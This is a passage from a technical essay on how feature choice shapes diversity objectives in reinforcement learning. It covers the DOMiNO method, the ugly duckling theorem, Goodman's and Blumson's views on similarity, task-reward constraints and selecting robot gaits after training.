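The same apparently neutral features can encourage opposite behaviours under different objectives. DOMiNO's objective favours standing still, the worst-case objective favours spreading out, and the inner product favours neither. For one-hot features, Zahavy and colleagues prove that the worst-case value cannot exceed −1/√d, where d is the number of features. A single policy that visits all d states equally often reaches this limit.

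Total variation distance removes the preference for standing still. It is usually defined as half the sum of the absolute differences, which puts both pairs of policies at the maximum distance of 1. (The distance of 2 given earlier for the walk and the hop is the sum before halving.) But like other measures based only on occupancy, total variation cannot rank pairs of policies that share no states.

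The walker's states also form a continuum, so the designer has to divide them into cells before using one-hot features, and choosing the size and shape of those cells is a choice of features. Splitting every cell in two could spread each moving policy over 20 cells and halve the squared distance between the two moving policies to 0.1. The two motionless policies would each stay in one cell, so the squared distance between them would remain 2.

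### Similar in what respect?

A theorem from philosophy suggests that no choice of features is neutral. Satosi Watanabe named it the theorem of the ugly duckling because it seems to imply that a duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other.

Given n objects, a predicate is anything that is true of some of them and false of the rest. If two predicates that pick out the same objects count as one, there are 2ⁿ possible predicates, one for each subset of the objects. The predicates that two particular objects share correspond to the subsets containing both, and each of the other n − 2 objects can be either in or out of such a subset. Any two objects therefore share 2ⁿ⁻² predicates.

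With the walk A, the hop B and the faster walk A′, there are eight predicates. Every pair shares exactly two of them, one of which is always "is one of the three". The other is "walks" for A and A′, "averages 1.0 m/s" for A and B, and "hops or averages 1.6 m/s" for B and A′. Counting shared predicates therefore does not make A more like A′ than like B. To get that result, someone has to treat "walks" as more important than "averages 1.0 m/s", or leave the second one out.

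The theorem has a close counterpart for feature maps. Suppose a designer tries to avoid choosing by including every possible feature that takes the values 0 and 1 on N states. Each state then has the value 1 in 2ᴺ⁻¹ features, and any two different states share 2ᴺ⁻² of them. The table of similarities is therefore

ΦΦᵀ = 2ᴺ⁻² (I + J),

where I is the identity matrix and every entry of J is 1. J has no effect on distances, because the occupancy measures of both policies sum to one. What remains is the one-hot distance multiplied by a constant. Including everything on equal terms therefore leads back to one-hot features, and under DOMiNO's objective to the preference for standing still.

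The philosopher Nelson Goodman used the same count in his essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, which appeared in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020). Goodman argues that calling two things similar is incomplete without saying in what respect, just as saying that something moves is incomplete without a frame of reference. At an airport, a bystander may group suitcases by shape and colour, while the pilot cares mostly about weight and the owners care about destination. Goodman applies the point to behaviour too. Someone told to "do that again" might reasonably ask whether to swat another fly or repeat the same dance movement.

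Goodman adds that once we say in what respect two things are similar, the word "similar" adds nothing. Saying that two suitcases are similar in weight just means that they weigh about the same. Claims about diverse policies can be rewritten in the same way. "These ten policies are diverse" becomes "these ten policies have different average joint positions", which is easier to check and harder to overrate.

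Blumson does not accept Goodman's low opinion of similarity. In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson calls the conclusion that all pairs are equally similar absurd, and argues that resemblance depends on shared properties weighted by how natural or important they are. Restricting which properties count does not always help. Blumson argues that under one influential restriction, due to David Armstrong, every object has at most one property, so any two different objects have nothing in common. Similarly, one-hot features give each state a single active feature that no other state shares.

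Weighting restores the ordinary judgement that A is more like A′ than like B. In a feature map, though, the weights are the scales of the features, so the designer still has to choose them. Goodman objected to weighting by importance because importance changes with context and people's interests. This is a problem for a philosopher who wants one fixed notion of similarity, but much less of one for an engineer with a particular robot and purpose. The theorem rules out neutral choices, but some choices are still better than others for a given use.

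### The task reward still applies

A defender of diversity methods can point out that the features are only part of the specification. Every policy in the set must also reach the fraction α of the best task value, so a policy can differ in bizarre ways only if it still does the task.

This protects whatever the task reward measures but doesn't limit harm that the reward omits. In the lava example, a route through lava loses no measured reward, so even α = 1 would allow it. If φ includes a lava feature, DOMiNO can even reward a policy for spending time on lava. Suppose one policy spends 5% of its time there and its nearest neighbour spends none. The first policy's diversity reward then has a positive weight on lava, so the policy earns more by staying there longer.

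The constraint may also fail to protect something the reward does include. Suppose the reward is 0.9 for standing upright plus 0.1 for keeping the motors cool, and the ordinary policy earns the full 1.0. With α = 0.9, another policy can overheat the motors at every step and still satisfy the constraint. Separate constraints like DOMiNiC's prevent this if the designer includes one for motor temperature.

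The slack matters more because DOMiNO may tend to use it up. In most of their experiments, Zahavy and colleagues found that a lower α gave more diversity, but this did not always happen when the walker's task was walking. One explanation they offer is that the multiplier settles at the lowest weight on the task reward that satisfies the constraint, so policies end up with values close to αv*. Lowering α enlarges the set of policies with at least that value, but not necessarily the set with almost exactly that value. They also suggest that walking at half performance is less stable, which leaves fewer distinct ways to do it. If the first explanation is right, a user who sets α to 0.9 should expect to lose about 10% of the task reward under most policies, not just in a rare worst case.

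Inverse reward design gives another reason for caution. On that view, a written reward is reliable mainly for the kind of behaviour that its designer had in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points for their cautious planner, and the best was the average features, φ̃, of a robot following the written reward in training. They think this worked because the test environments resembled the training ones. Suppose that every w of length at most 1 remained plausible. The planner would then choose the path whose features, φ, maximise

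min over ‖w‖ ≤ 1 of w·(φ − φ̃) = −‖φ − φ̃‖.

If the plausible weights were uncertain enough, a cautious planner would keep the feature distance from the ordinary behaviour as small as possible, whereas DOMiNO makes the distances between policies as large as possible. The weights are rarely that uncertain, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note a drawback of cautious planning, which is that the planner would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. But the less a designer trusts the task reward outside familiar behaviour, the more dangerous it is to send policies far from that behaviour.

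### Choosing from the set afterwards

The engineer can also reject bad policies after training, which is a stronger defence because the engineer can use criteria that appear in neither the reward nor the features. For example, an engineer who had never thought about noise would hear a loud gait in the first test and could pick a quieter one.

Choosing from a set of policies helps only if at least one is acceptable. Suppose that 10% of the gaits that satisfy the constraint are quiet, and that noise is unrelated to the features. If the ten policies were independent draws from these gaits, the chance of at least one quiet gait would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If only 1% of the gaits were quiet, the chance would be about 10%. Ten copies of the same gait would give no better chance than one, so diversity in joint positions can help the engineer even though joint positions don't measure noise.

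However, DOMiNO's policies aren't independent draws. The method favours extreme feature values, which may coincide with noise. One way of standing that it found for the walker was stamping.

The engineer must also be able to notice what is wrong with a policy. On a real robot, noise is obvious within seconds, but gearbox wear may take weeks to appear. A person watching a simulation can't hear the noise either. Rejecting a policy after testing it on the real robot may be too late if the test itself damages the robot.

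When no policy in the set is acceptable, the engineer can use the failures to revise the reward or the features before training again. The method was meant to shorten this loop of training, looking and adjusting, and it may still do so, since ten different failures usually reveal more about what is missing than one does. Zahavy and colleagues also mention that their policies are interpretable because the diversity rewards are linear in the features. An engineer who likes one gait can compare its successor features with the others' and turn the difference into weights for the next reward. These weights can include only quantities already in φ, so if the engineer likes the gait because it is quiet and φ does not measure noise, the weights may reward its knee angle instead.

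### Broad features and foresight

The best answer to the original argument is that listing every quantity that might matter takes less foresight than writing the right reward. The dog's three-legged standing supports this, since the researchers only had to record the joints. The lava experiment also supports it, because the raw sensor readings helped the robot avoid a danger the designer had not imagined.

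Using every available observation as a feature still leaves out whatever the simulator or sensors do not report. For example, joint positions and velocities do not include the force of a footstep or the temperature of a motor. Someone chose the simulator's observations, usually for controlling the body, and an engineer who accepts them as features adopts that choice without examining it.

Using a broad set of features also weakens the pressure to vary any one of them. Suppose there are 30 features, including impact force, and a policy can set the average of each to 0 or 1 independently. Two policies that differ in every feature except impact force are √29 apart, which is 98% of the maximum distance, √30. With only two features, policies that agree on impact force can reach at most 71% of the maximum. A method that maximises distance therefore gains much less by varying impact force, and so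 the noise of the gait, when it is one feature among 30.

The engineer can compensate by training more policies, which adds training and inspection time, or by giving impact force a larger scale, which requires knowing that noise deserves extra weight. Broad features give an engineer who has overlooked noise some chance of finding a quiet gait in the set. An engineer who already knows that the robot must be quiet would do better to put noise into the task reward or set a separate limit on it, and to keep the diversity features for quantities whose best values are still unknown.
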